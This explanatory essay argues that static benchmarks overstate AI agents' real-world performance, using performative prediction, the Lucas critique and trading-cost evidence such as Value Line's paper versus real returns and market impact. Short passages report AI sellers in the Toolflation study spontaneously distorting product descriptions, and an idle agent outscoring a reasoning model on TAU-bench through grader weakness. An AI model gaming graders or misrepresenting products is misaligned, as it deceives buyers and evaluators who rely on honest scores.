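# Why AI agents' test scores may not hold when the environment reacts

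## What a static test assumes, and how environments react

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human supervision, such as clicking through a website, running commands, placing orders or negotiating a price. Developers and buyers judge agents mainly by benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically scored tasks. Most benchmarks are static evaluations, in which the agent's actions do not change how the environment or the other parties in it behave. Many places where people want to use agents are reactive environments, where prices, people, rivals or access rules change because of what the agent does. A high score in a static evaluation may not carry over to a reactive environment. Investors had the same problem with trading strategies decades before anyone tested a language model.

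*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reviews existing definitions of agents and finds that many researchers treat "agentic" as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it works in a complex environment, pursues goals without being told how to reach them, needs little supervision, or lets a language model decide the next step. The paper's examples of what makes an environment complex include multiple stakeholders and unexpected changes, which a static evaluation mostly removes.

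### What an agent benchmark scores

A benchmark needs a task, an environment and a grader. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, gives booking a flight from San Francisco to Detroit as an example of a task. The agent works in the environment, which may consist of databases, software containers or websites. It then submits its result to the grader, which marks it a success or a failure. The main score is usually the share of tasks the agent passes.

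In a static test, the agent can change the environment, but nobody else changes their behavior in response. *WebArena* (2023) gives agents working copies of common kinds of website, and in one task the agent plans a route around Pittsburgh's art museums and saves it to a file in a code repository. In *WebHarbor* (2026), a suite of 153 rebuilt websites with 3,518 tasks, agents can log in, book and buy, and the site records the purchase. But the shop does not reprice an item after the agent's fifth order, and no one at the company suspects that the customer is a bot. A replay, which is a test on recorded data, is even more static because the data stays the same whatever the agent does.

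Designers have good reasons for building tests this way. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) criticizes static benchmarks for agents but acknowledges that they are standardized, repeatable and easy to compare across models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also notes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that automated benchmarks may particularly suit organizations short of time, expertise or resources.

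The alternative is a live trial, in which the agent acts on real markets, sites or people as events happen, but live trials are messy. When *WebHarbor* ran two older benchmarks on the live web, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one, and website changes had made 22% of the tasks in the other obsolete. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of 420 tasks on 108 live websites, warns that its absolute scores will drift. If a site blocks one agent on Tuesday and admits another on Wednesday, their scores are a poor basis for ranking them.

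All of this is a fair argument for using static tests to compare models, but a weaker one for using them to predict results. Someone comparing two models can treat the 38% as noise, but someone who wants an agent to book real flights needs to know about it. An interactive simulation, in which simulated parties respond to the agent, is a compromise, though its usefulness depends on how closely those parties resemble real ones.

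### Prices, behaviour and access

Reactions take three main forms: prices move, other parties change their behaviour, and somebody withdraws access.

Price movement is easiest to see in financial markets, and the later cases use market terms throughout. The bid is the highest price anyone is currently offering to pay, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell. The gap between them is the spread. The order book lists all the standing offers and their quantities. Traders express small differences in basis points. One basis point is one hundredth of one percent, so 50 basis points on $1 million is $5,000.

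Suppose the bid for a share is $10.00 and the ask is $10.02. A trader wants 800 shares, but the order book holds only 300 at $10.02, and the next 500 cost $10.05 each. The trader pays just under $10.04 on average, about 29 basis points more than the midpoint of $10.01. Other sellers may then notice the buying and raise their offers. Market impact is the price change that a trader's own orders cause, at the trader's expense. It adds to other execution frictions, such as fees, delays and partly filled orders.

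A backtest replays past market data to estimate what a trading strategy would have earned. Nobody placed the strategy's orders, so the recorded prices contain no response to them. Analysts often summarize a backtest with a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of that return. A strategy that returns 10% a year when the risk-free rate is 4%, with a variability of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If trading costs that the backtest left out reduce the return by three percentage points, the ratio halves. Implementation shortfall measures the gap between results on paper and in the market, and capacity is the largest scale at which a strategy still earns more than it costs to carry out.

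Behaviour can change without a market crash or a clever enemy. *Toolflation* (2026) describes a simulated store of software tools in which an AI seller runs each tool. In every round, the seller sees facts about its own tool, the public descriptions of all the tools, and how often buyers selected each one in the previous round. Its whole instruction is a single sentence that sets the objective of being selected more often next round and allows it to replace or keep its description. The prompt does not encourage exaggeration or require truthfulness. According to the paper's subtitle, the sellers distorted the market spontaneously.

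*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a milder case. The researchers showed an AI seller an AI shopper's simulated demand for eight mousepads and asked how to change the description of one of them. The seller proposed a new title, using only features the product already had. In both set-ups, a shopping agent's score on the original descriptions comes from a catalogue that the sellers have since rewritten.

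The most drastic way an environment can react is by withdrawing the agent's access. When prices move in response to the agent, it gets worse terms, but if a platform or trading partner limits, blocks or bans its account, even a good strategy may earn nothing.

### Why the other side reacts

People may react to an agent in the same way for different reasons, and some want nothing from it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car. Pedestrians and other drivers may behave differently around the car, so it may meet traffic its designers didn't expect and fail, even though nobody is trying to make it fail.

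In a self-interested response, a party acts for its own benefit, and any loss to the agent is a by-product. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a "Jury", which designs a rule for classifying people, and a "Contestant", who knows the rule and can change his attributes, with some effort or expense, before the Jury applies it. These changes may make the rule much less accurate.

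*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) separates gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which also changes the underlying quantity. A seller improves if it responds to the arrival of shopping agents by delivering faster, but it is gaming if it adds "top rated" to its listing when it has no ratings.

In deliberate opposition, an adaptive opponent studies the agent and changes its own behaviour to gain from the agent's weaknesses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that the same mathematics can cover both milder reactions and adversarial attacks, which alter an input as little as possible to get a different output. But the difference in motive probably matters a good deal for testing. Past data or known incentives may give a rough idea of how indifferent or self-interested parties will respond. An adaptive opponent looks for the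 cases where the agent does worst, and an average over ordinary cases contains little information about those.

### An invented example: undercutting a rival

Suppose an agent sells a product that costs it $1.50 a unit. Each day, 100 customers buy one unit each from the cheaper seller, and they split evenly when prices are equal. The only rival charges $2.00. In a static evaluation that price is fixed, so the agent undercuts it at $1.90, takes all 100 customers and earns 40 cents on each.

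| Agent's choice and rival's response | Final price | Agent's customers | Agent's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercuts; rival stays at $2.00 | $1.90 | 100 | $40 |
| Undercuts; rival matches | $1.90 | 50 | $20 |
| Undercuts; the two fight down | $1.60 | 50 | $5 |
| Charges $2.00, as the rival does | $2.00 | 50 | $25 |

The actual profit is half the static score of $40 if the rival matches the price cut, and one eighth of it if there is a price war. Leaving the price at $2.00 (bottom row) earns $25, which is less than $40 but more than the price cut earns after either response from the rival. So the static evaluation overstates the profit and, more seriously, picks the wrong strategy.

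How wrong a static test is depends on how quickly the rival reacts. Over 30 days, charging $2.00 throughout earns $750. Undercutting earns more if the rival takes at least eight days to match the lower price. If the rival's response immediately brings both prices down to $1.60, undercutting earns more only if that response takes at least 18 days to come. A test with a fixed rival leaves out this delay, even though the choice of strategy depends on it.

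### The same point in symbols

Write π for the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into actions. Write z for the situation it faces (the customers, the rival's price, the contents of a page) and s(π, z) for its score there. A static evaluation estimates

E[s(π, z)], with z drawn from D,

where D is a fixed distribution of situations. Deployment pays out

E[s(π, z)], with z drawn from D(π),

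and D(π) depends on the policy. In the pricing example, D has the rival at $2.00 every time, while D(π) for an undercutting policy has it at $1.90 or $1.60.

Adding more test questions does not help with this, because a larger sample just gives a tighter estimate of the average under D. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the broader set of similar questions. Neither measure allows for questions that change because the model is answering them.

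*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard statement of the problem in machine learning. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that judges a loan applicant risky charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper replaces the usual fixed data distribution D with a map D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on that distribution. The paper also uses ε to limit how far the distribution can move for a given change in the model. When ε = 0, the problem is static again.

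Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, split the performative risk in two. Let φ be the model that was in use when the data came in. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A static evaluation measures the first term. The bracket is the effect of the reaction, which data from before deployment do not show. The definition of ε implies that the bracket is small when reactions are weak or the new model closely resembles the old one, provided that small changes in the data do not make the loss jump. This is the best formal defence of static testing. It suggests that an agent that behaves much like the people already in a market may provoke very little reaction.

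Mandal and colleagues extend the idea to agents that take a sequence of actions, where the policy may affect both the rewards and how one situation leads to the next. In one of their examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between actions a and b. If it picks a with frequency θ, then a gives a reward of 0.5 − εθ and b gives 0.5 + εθ. If ε is 0.2 and the agent picks a a quarter of the time, a gives 0.45, b gives 0.55, and the agent averages 0.525. Anyone who replays the log will conclude that the agent should always pick b and expect 0.55. Once it does, b gives 0.50, and the agent is worse off than before. New data do not reveal the mistake, because a now gives 0.50 too, so switching back looks no better.

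Economists made a version of this argument much earlier. In the 1970s governments compared policies using statistical models of the economy, with parameters estimated from past data. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that households and firms base their decisions on the policy they expect, so parameters that summarize those decisions change when the policy does. Accurate forecasts under the old policy therefore don't show that a model can predict the effects of a new one.

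In one of Lucas's examples, the economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit would raise investment, implicitly assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. But governments use such credits as a temporary stimulus, and a firm that expects a credit to end will hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that switching on a short-lived credit could have about seven times the effect calculated under the assumption of permanence. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5.

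The Lucas critique also applies to AI agents, although firms that all watch the tax code may not notice one shopping agent among millions of customers. The concern grows with the agent's size or the number of copies of it making the same choices.

Prediction can still work when people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the pessimistic view to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast comes true even after it is published. Lucas thought it was possible to estimate how people respond to stable, well-understood rules. Both answers require a model of the response, which a static evaluation lacks.

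### Other reasons why scores mislead

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. The environment's reactions are one of several causes of this gap, and the causes have different remedies.

If benchmark questions get into a model's training data, its score rises without any gain in ability. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, though the test can still be static. In July 2026, NIST announced a testing programme whose datasets developers cannot see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

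An agent games the grader when it scores points without doing the work. Kang's best example is TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark on which an agent that did nothing outscored one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Some requests should be refused, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the grader could not distinguish refusing from doing nothing. A better grader fixes that problem, but the grader in the pricing example is already correct, because the agent really does earn $40 against a rival that never changes its price.

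Ordinary change over time is easy to confuse with reaction to the agent, because both make the world differ from the test. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) distinguishes them by cause. Most work on changing environments assumes that shifts are independent of the agent's policy, while in the performative case the policy causes them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) criticizes *WebArena* and other well-known benchmarks for their static environments, but the change it addresses is updates to the software servers that provide agents' tools. Most of those updates would presumably have happened with no agent connected. In practice, the two kinds of change are hard to tell apart without a comparison group. For example, a site may redesign its checkout page for its own reasons or to keep bots out, and the agent fails in both cases.

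### When reactions help

The bracketed term in the formula is not necessarily harmful. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast traffic forecasts with video recommendations. A forecast of light traffic can defeat itself as drivers crowd onto the road, while a recommendation can fulfil itself because people click on what a site displays prominently. A model can thus do well by learning what people want or by steering them towards what it predicts, and a static evaluation captures only the learning.

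The invented seller has an opportunity of this kind. Suppose it raises its price to $2.10. If its rival's price stays fixed at $2.00, the agent sells nothing, and a static evaluation scores the move at zero. But if the rival also raises its price to $2.10 and customers keep buying, the agent sells 50 units a day at a margin of 60 cents. It then earns $30 a day, more than it gets by charging $2.00, because customers pay the higher price.

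## Value Line: the same stock picks on paper and in a real fund

The Value Line Investment Survey is an American newsletter that ranks about 1,700 stocks every week by how well it expects them to perform over the next six to twelve months. The best 100 or so get rank 1 and the worst get rank 5. *An Analysis of Value Line's Ability to Forecast Long-Run Returns* (Benesh and Perfect, 1997) reports the company's own figures for 1965 to 1990. A hypothetical portfolio of only rank 1 stocks, updated weekly, gained 15,641%, while a hypothetical portfolio of only rank 5 stocks lost 98%.

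Value Line also runs a mutual fund. Leinweber's *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (2002) compares the fund's returns from 1979 to 1991 with those of a paper portfolio of the newsletter's picks. The paper portfolio returned 26.2% a year and the fund 16.1%. At those rates, $1 grows in ten years to about $10.25 on paper and about $4.45 in the fund. According to Leinweber, the fund made the trades the newsletter recommended, but slightly later, to avoid trading ahead of subscribers.

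Leinweber attributes the gap to the cost of carrying out the trades. The comparison is a famous illustration of that cost, but the cost probably explains only part of the gap.

### Implementation shortfall

A paper portfolio contains everything an investor has decided to hold, bought at the midpoint between bid and ask at the moment of the decision. Its trades incur no commission or spread, have no market impact, and always go through. Leinweber credits Treynor's *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?* (1981) with first suggesting that investors measure their costs by comparing real and paper portfolios. Perold (1988) gave the difference its name in *The Implementation Shortfall* and measured it as the return on the paper portfolio minus the return on the real one.

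Treynor also explains why the difference can be much larger than the broker's commission. Sellers are the small part of the investing public that has a reason to sell, and that reason may be bad news the buyer has not heard. Buyers tend to overlook this and assume the seller is a random member of the public. In Treynor's view, the cost of trading with such sellers dwarfs commissions and transfer taxes. A backtest leaves this cost out because it assumes that shares are available at the recorded price whoever is selling them.

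Cesari, Marzo and Zagaglia (2012), in *Effective Trade Execution*, write out Perold's measure for an investor who may not get all the shares. Let X be the number of shares the investor wants, x the number it gets and p the average price it pays. Let P_d be the price at the time of the decision and P_N the price at the end of the period. Then

shortfall = x(p − P_d) + (X − x)(P_N − P_d) + fees.

The execution cost is x(p − P_d), the extra amount paid for the shares the investor bought. It is convenient to include fees in this cost. The opportunity cost is (X − x)(P_N − P_d), the gain missed on the shares the investor failed to buy.

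Suppose a fund decides to buy 10,000 shares at $50.00. It gets 8,000 of them at an average of $50.30 and pays $80 in commission. The price ends at $51.00.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on paper | 10,000 × $1.00 | $10,000 |
| Real gain | 8,000 × $0.70 − $80 | $5,520 |
| Implementation shortfall | $10,000 − $5,520 | $4,480 |
| of which execution cost | 8,000 × $0.30 + $80 | $2,480 |
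| of which opportunity cost | 2,000 × $1.00 | $2,000 |

The shortfall is about 0.9% of the $500,000 the fund meant to invest. The commission, the only part that appears on a bill, makes up less than 2% of the shortfall.

Failing to buy some shares can also save money. If the price had ended at $49.00, the fund would have avoided a $2,000 loss on the 2,000 shares it didn't get, and the shortfall would have been only $480. But these savings may not offset the missed gains, because a fund that refuses to pay more than a set price will usually get all its shares when the price is falling and fewer when it is rising. The fund then ends up with a higher proportion of bad picks than it intended.

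Cesari and colleagues also describe an extension by Wagner and Glass that separates out the cost of delay. Suppose the share had risen to $50.20 by the time the fund's order reached the market. Of the $2,480 execution cost, $1,600 would then come from the delay, $800 from the trading itself and $80 from the commission. The delay matters in Value Line's case because the fund waited on purpose. The same accounting would work for an AI agent if someone recorded its decisions as well as its actions.

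### What 13,651 purchases cost

Leinweber also analysed 13,651 share purchases, worth nearly $2 billion, that one of the largest US corporate pension plans made in 1991. The orders ranged from 100 shares to more than 400,000. Some took up to 21 trading days, but the fund eventually filled them all, so there was no opportunity cost to estimate. The cost of each trade was the price paid minus the price when the fund decided to buy, plus commission.

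In the pension fund's records, trading costs rose only slightly with the size of the order. The usual expectation was a steep rise, which Thomas Loeb had modeled by asking brokers and market makers about blocks of different sizes. The largest trades cost much less than his model predicted. Leinweber attributes this to skilled traders, who gave the big orders more attention and carried them out when conditions were good.

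Surprisingly, small orders, which everyone regarded as "no-brainers", made the largest single contribution to the fund's total trading costs. They had both the highest and the lowest costs in percentage terms. Costs still rose slightly with order size overall, so small orders presumably contributed this much in large part because there were so many of them. A fund that treats 100-share orders as free can lose a good deal of money without noticing if it places thousands of them a year.

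Leinweber suspected an error and checked the results against the original transaction records in three ways. The results held up, and readers in several countries later sent in charts of their own trades with the same trumpet shape, spread widely for small orders and narrowly for large ones. But the shape may be weaker evidence about trading skill than it seems. A share price moves for many reasons between the decision and the purchase, and the shortfall includes every such movement as a cost or a profit. Among thousands of small orders, some are bound to coincide with large movements. Many of the pension fund's purchases showed a profit, and the fund can hardly have pushed those prices down by buying.

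An update covers more than 14,000 trades made in 2001 by Aronson+Partners, a US investment manager. Leinweber puts their total value at $18 billion. Some trades had costs totaling $15.1 million and others had profits totaling $8.8 million, for a net cost of $6.3 million. Leinweber gives this as 35 basis points, but $6.3 million is 3.5 basis points of $18 billion, so at least one of the published figures is wrong. More than 92% of the $15.1 million came from orders smaller than a quarter of the stock's average daily volume.

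A fund's trading speed also affects the shortfall. Leinweber recounts an exercise by Bodurtha and Quinn in which traders bought 350 stocks to track the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies. For the first 50 trading days they bought patiently, and the shortfall stayed close to zero. As they began to lose patience, they went from bidding for roughly 35% of the remaining shares to bidding for all of them, and they offered higher prices. The shortfall rose sharply, and they finished on day 67. Leinweber reads this as clear evidence that patient trading reduces the shortfall. It probably does, but the shares still missing after 50 days may also have been the hardest to buy at any speed.

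### The price nobody sees

The true cost of a trade is the difference between the price the investor paid and what the price would have been without the trade. Nobody can observe that second price, so Leinweber calls true costs "fundamentally immeasurable" and treats implementation shortfall as a good substitute.

The substitute can be very inaccurate for any single trade. In the invented example, the fund paid $50.30 for shares that were at $50.00 when it decided to buy. If good news would have raised the price to $50.25 anyway, the fund's buying cost it 5 cents a share, or $400. If the price would otherwise have fallen to $49.90, the buying cost 40 cents a share, or $3,200. The shortfall is $2,400 before commission in both cases.

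Averaging over many trades cancels out unrelated price movements if they go in both directions, but it works less well with a good stock picker. Value Line gives a stock rank 1 because it expects the price to rise, so a rise between the decision and the purchase may be the forecast coming true. In that case, the fund loses money by buying late, but its orders didn't cause the loss, and buying more slowly would increase it.

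*David vs Goliath (You against the Markets)* (2016) tries to divide the shortfall into market impact, which comes from the trader's own decisions, and market timing, which comes from everybody else's. A buyer who splits up an order pays, on each purchase, for every price change since the decision. Suppose the fund decides to buy when the price is $50.00, then buys 4,000 shares at $50.20 and later another 4,000 at $50.40. The later purchase costs 40 cents a share more than the decision price, but 20 cents of that rise had already happened by the earlier purchase. The task is to decide how much of each 20-cent rise the fund caused.

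This is hard even in principle in a reactive environment, because other people's decisions may be responses to the fund's. Cesari and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that buys 10,000 shares by ordering 500 every 15 minutes for five hours. Other traders can soon spot the pattern, predict the next order and push up the price. Their decisions cause the rise, but they would have decided differently if the fund had not been buying.

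The paper portfolio's $10,000 gain in the example depends on a final price of $51.00, which may be that high partly because the fund bought 8,000 shares. A paper return can therefore include gains that would not exist if nobody had traded on the recommendation.

### Where ten percentage points a year went

The gap between Value Line's paper portfolio and its fund was 10.1 percentage points a year. Trading costs would have to be very high to produce that gap alone. CBS News' *The Value Line Enigma* cites an estimate by Hulbert that an investor who bought only rank 1 stocks, and sold them as soon as they lost that rank, would have a turnover of about 200% a year. If that means replacing the whole portfolio twice, the investor's purchases and sales add up to four times the portfolio's value each year. To lose 10.1 points, the investor would have to lose an average of about 2.5% of the value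 of each trade. The fund in the invented example lost about 0.6% on the shares it bought.

Studies of other strategies mostly find smaller gaps. In *Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors*, Johansson, Sabbatucci and Tamoni (2025) built versions of five well-known stock-picking strategies out of funds that investors can buy. These earned 2 to 4 percentage points a year less than the paper versions, and trading costs and the fees for borrowing shares accounted for 58% of the difference. Patton and Weller (2018) estimated that implementing momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and bet against recent losers, cost mutual funds 7.2% to 7.6% a year between 1970 and 2016. But about half of that cost arose because mutual funds cannot bet against shares, which a buyer of Value Line's top picks doesn't need to do. Trading was probably more expensive in the 1980s than in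 later decades, so the comparable gap for Value Line may be more than 4 points. Even so, these comparisons leave a large part of Value Line's gap unexplained.

Academic tests of the rankings agree that costs matter but disagree on how much. Benesh and Perfect summarize a study by Holloway in which buying the rank 1 stocks and holding them for a year earned an excess return of about 8.6% a year after reasonable transaction costs. Trading every week to keep up with the list earned no excess return after those costs. *An evaluation of the performance of portfolios* (1988) covers 1976 to 1982 and finds that neither active trading nor passive investing in rank 1 stocks did significantly better after costs than randomly selected stocks. *The Value Line Enigma* (2000), an academic article with the same title as the CBS News piece, covers 1965 to 1996 and finds it doubtful that anyone could have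 made abnormal profits after costs. These studies suggest that costs could wipe out the advantage of following the list closely, but they don't show that costs were as high as ten points a year.

The fund's delay may account for some of the rest. *Testing and Aggressive Investment Strategy Using Value Line Ranks*, which studies active trading on the recommendations from 1974 to 1981, tentatively suggests that much of the abnormal return comes from timing, because the market does not absorb information instantly. Affleck-Graves and Mendenhall, also summarized by Benesh and Perfect, found that stocks promoted to rank 1 did significantly better than stocks demoted to rank 5 only if a large earnings surprise preceded the change. Share prices tend to drift in the direction of such a surprise for some time after the announcement, so a fund that waits while Value Line's subscribers buy misses the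 beginning of the drift.

Subscribers could widen the gap by both lowering the fund's return and raising the paper portfolio's. When they buy a newly promoted stock, they raise the price that the fund pays a little later. If the paper portfolio "bought" at the price before publication, the same rise counts as a gain on paper. Opdyke and Kim (2004), in *Winning Stock Picker's Losing Fund*, also mention hedge funds that tried to predict which stocks would move up from rank 2 to rank 1, so that they could buy before the newsletter came out.

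CBS News points out that a mutual fund has operating expenses, unlike a newsletter's list of stocks. An annual charge of 1% would explain about a tenth of the gap.

The fund also may not have held the stocks on the list. Kiplinger's *A Value Line Fund Breaks With Tradition* reports that the managers relied heavily on the rankings for years, until a new manager took over in 2009. Opdyke and Kim found that the fund followed the rankings less closely. In the five years to December 2003, the Value Line approach gained nearly 76% and the fund lost 19%, a gap of about 16 percentage points a year. They attributed much of the gap to managers who bought stocks ranked as low as 3 in the hope of improving on the system.

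Their article also contains something close to a controlled comparison. An independent company, First Trust, ran a fund that bought only the top 100 stocks. Its managers downloaded the new list every Friday and made the changes over the following week. Between June 2003 and September 2004, First Trust's fund gained 12.4%, while Value Line's own fund gained 3.1%. Both funds traded real shares, so the existence of trading costs can't explain the difference. In March 2004, Value Line gave its fund to a manager who moved about 95% of it into rank 1 stocks. Over nearly six months under that manager, the fund lost about 2%, while First Trust's lost about 2.5%. These periods are short and long after 1991, so the results can't show that Value Line's fund was already departing from the list in the 1980s. But they make it risky to take Leinweber's word that the trades were the same.

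An error in the paper record looks less likely to be the main cause. The academic article on the "enigma" found that the recommendations had done better than existing models of stock returns predicted, and Mark Hulbert, who supplied some of the data, corroborated its calculations. The blog Daily Speculations later compared Value Line's reported results with those of FVL, a real fund that follows the list and updates its holdings every quarter. FVL earned 4.6% a year on average. Value Line reported 6.0% for a paper portfolio updated weekly and 4.7% for one updated annually, so the real fund was at most 1.4 percentage points behind.

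## How much money a trading strategy can carry

The gap between Value Line's fund and its paper portfolio would probably have been wider if the fund had been larger. A fund ten times the size has to buy ten times as many shares in the same hundred companies, and it pays more for each share. At some size, called the strategy's capacity, these costs use up everything the strategy earns. For momentum strategies, researchers have estimated capacities from $200 million to tens of billions of dollars.

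### The square-root rule

Investors usually break a large order into many small ones and place them over hours or days. Researchers call the whole series a metaorder. According to the square-root rule, a metaorder moves the price, on average, by

impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q / V).

Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, and V is the number the market trades in a day. σ is the share's daily volatility, roughly the size of a typical day's price change, and Y is a constant close to 1.

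Suppose σ is 2% and Y is 1. Buying 1% of a day's volume moves the price by 0.2%, or 20 basis points. Buying 4% moves it by 40 basis points. The second order is four times as large and its extra cost per share is twice as high, so its total extra cost is eight times as high. The average extra cost per share is lower than the final price change because the buyer got the first shares before the price had moved far. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) note in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* that the price also follows a square-root path during the trading, which makes the average cost two-thirds of the final impact.

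The most thorough test of the rule is *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024). Sato and Kanazawa used the records of every account that traded on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated a trader's consecutive orders in the same direction as one metaorder and estimated the exponent for 2,299 sets of stock data. The average was 0.489, close to the 0.5 of a square root. Their method also gave 0.489 on simulated prices that followed an exact square root, so the small difference probably comes from the method. When they estimated the exponent separately for each of 1,293 active traders, the average was 0.493.

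US evidence is mostly consistent with this. In *Price Impact in Closing Auctions, Opening Auctions, and Continuous Markets*, Goyal, Jegadeesh and Wu (2025) found that a square-root curve fits US data from 2012 to 2021 significantly better than a straight line. For an order of 1% of daily volume in the auction that sets a share's closing price, the estimated cost is 17.7 basis points under the square-root model, compared with 2.35 under an earlier linear model.

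*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimated an exponent of 0.50 for Apple shares, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66. This is weaker evidence, because it covers one company and Vasaikar had to infer which anonymous trades belonged together. Such grouping can exaggerate the impact about twofold, so Y for Apple could be from 0.34 to 0.69.

The rule works less well for very small and very large orders. *Co-impact* (2018) finds that it holds fairly well between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Below about 0.01%, the measured impact stops shrinking with order size, because small orders often coincide with other people's orders in the same direction, and all of them move the price together. This could matter for copies of the same AI trading agent, because each account might be tiny and still face the price impact of their combined order.

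Other studies find different curves for market impact. *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (2018), which uses a large database of US institutional trades, finds that impact is proportional to size for small orders and to the square root of size for larger ones. *Beyond the square root* (2014) finds that a logarithm fits better than a square root across orders whose share of daily volume varies by a factor of more than 100,000. A logarithm flattens faster, so the largest orders would cost less than the square-root rule implies.

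Bouchaud and colleagues call the rule one of the most robust regularities in the study of how markets work, but they say its explanation is still debated. Without an accepted explanation, it is hard to know how far the rule holds beyond the order sizes people have tested.

### Trading fast or slowly

A trader with a large order also has to decide how long to take over it. In the standard model, which Almgren and Chriss published in 2000, trading fast increases market impact, while trading slowly exposes the trader to unrelated price movements. The trader picks the schedule that minimizes

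expected cost + λ × variance of the cost,

where λ measures the trader's dislike of risk. If λ is zero, the best schedule is a constant rate until the deadline. A more cautious trader does more of the trading early. The original model assumes that impact is proportional to trading speed. At a constant rate, taking twice as long then halves the part of the cost that depends on speed, but it raises the standard deviation of the cost by about 41%.

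This doesn't fit well with the square-root rule, which doesn't include speed. Bouchaud and colleagues compare two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of the market's volume while it trades and the other 1%. Under the rule, the two have essentially the same impact, even though the first takes ten times as long. *Beyond the square root* finds instead that speed and duration matter separately. If Bouchaud and colleagues are right, trading slowly saves less than the Almgren–Chriss model implies. A patient trader may still save on the spread by waiting for others to accept its price.

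### From trading costs to capacity

Let a be the annual return a strategy earns before market impact, and let A be the money invested in it. If the fund doubles in size and keeps the same strategy, each of its orders doubles too. By the square-root rule, the cost per dollar traded then grows in proportion to √A. The fund still trades the same amount for each dollar it holds, so its annual cost is b√A, where b depends on how much it trades and on how volatile and liquid its shares are. The net return is

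r(A) = a − b√A,

which reaches zero at A₀ = (a/b)².

The profit in dollars is A × r(A) = aA − bA^(3/2). It peaks when its derivative, a − (3/2)b√A, is zero, which happens at √A = 2a/(3b). The fund's size is then 4/9 of A₀, and its net return is a/3.

Take an invented strategy with a return of 6% before impact and a capacity of $900 million:

| Money invested | Net return | Annual profit |
|---|---|---|
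| $10 million | 5.4% | $0.5 million |
| $100 million | 4.0% | $4 million |
| $400 million | 2.0% | $8 million |
| $900 million | 0% | $0 |
| $1.6 billion | −2.0% | −$32 million |

Past $400 million, each extra dollar reduces the total profit, although the fund still makes money. A manager who charges a percentage of assets may want to keep growing the fund anyway, because total fees rise with its size.

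Capacity is very sensitive to trading costs. Halving them quadruples A₀, because b is squared. The twofold uncertainty in Vasaikar's estimate of Y could change a capacity estimate by a factor of four.

### One firm's real trades

*Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2012) estimates capacity from the internal records of a large investment firm. The data cover 5.3 million orders, worth $721 billion, in 19 developed stock markets between August 1998 and December 2011. For each order, the firm recorded the trade it intended, the price when its model chose the trade, the price when the order reached the market, and the prices and quantities it got. The paper could measure Perold's implementation shortfall directly because these records include intended trades, while public trading records contain only executed ones.

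The average shortfall was 13 basis points, or about 20 when trades were weighted by value, because the largest trades cost the most. The firm's software split orders into randomly sized pieces and sent them at random times, which makes it harder for other traders to spot a pattern. It mostly offered prices and waited for someone to accept them. The average order was 1.2% of a share's daily volume, and the square root of that percentage had more effect on cost than any other variable in the model.

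The authors then applied the firm's costs to four standard strategies, each of which buys one group of shares and bets against another:

- Size buys small companies and bets against large ones.
- Value buys shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value and bets against expensive ones.
- Momentum buys the past year's winners and bets against its losers.
- Short-term reversal buys the past month's losers and bets against its winners.

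The table gives results for US shares. The annual costs are for funds whose trading would match the firm's actual trading in those shares, and the net returns are based on each strategy's average return since 1926.

| Strategy | Monthly turnover | Annual trading cost | Expected net return | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 50% | 1.46% | 1.16% | $103 billion |
| Value | 68% | 1.54% | 2.34% | $83 billion |
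| Momentum | 127% | 3.51% | 4.34% | $52 billion |
| Short-term reversal | 305% | 6.75% | 1.52% | $9 billion |

Of the four strategies, short-term reversal has the highest return before costs, at about 8.3%, but by far the lowest capacity, because it trades so much.

The break-even sizes are well beyond the range of the data. Momentum's measured cost comes from trading that would support a $3.7 billion fund, but its break-even size is $52 billion, 14 times as large. With the same measured cost, the simple formula above gives momentum a capacity of only about $18.5 billion. The authors' model gives more, presumably because it treats part of the cost as independent of order size. They acknowledge that they can't say what impact larger orders than the firm's would have. Most of the firm's orders were below 5% of a stock's daily volume.

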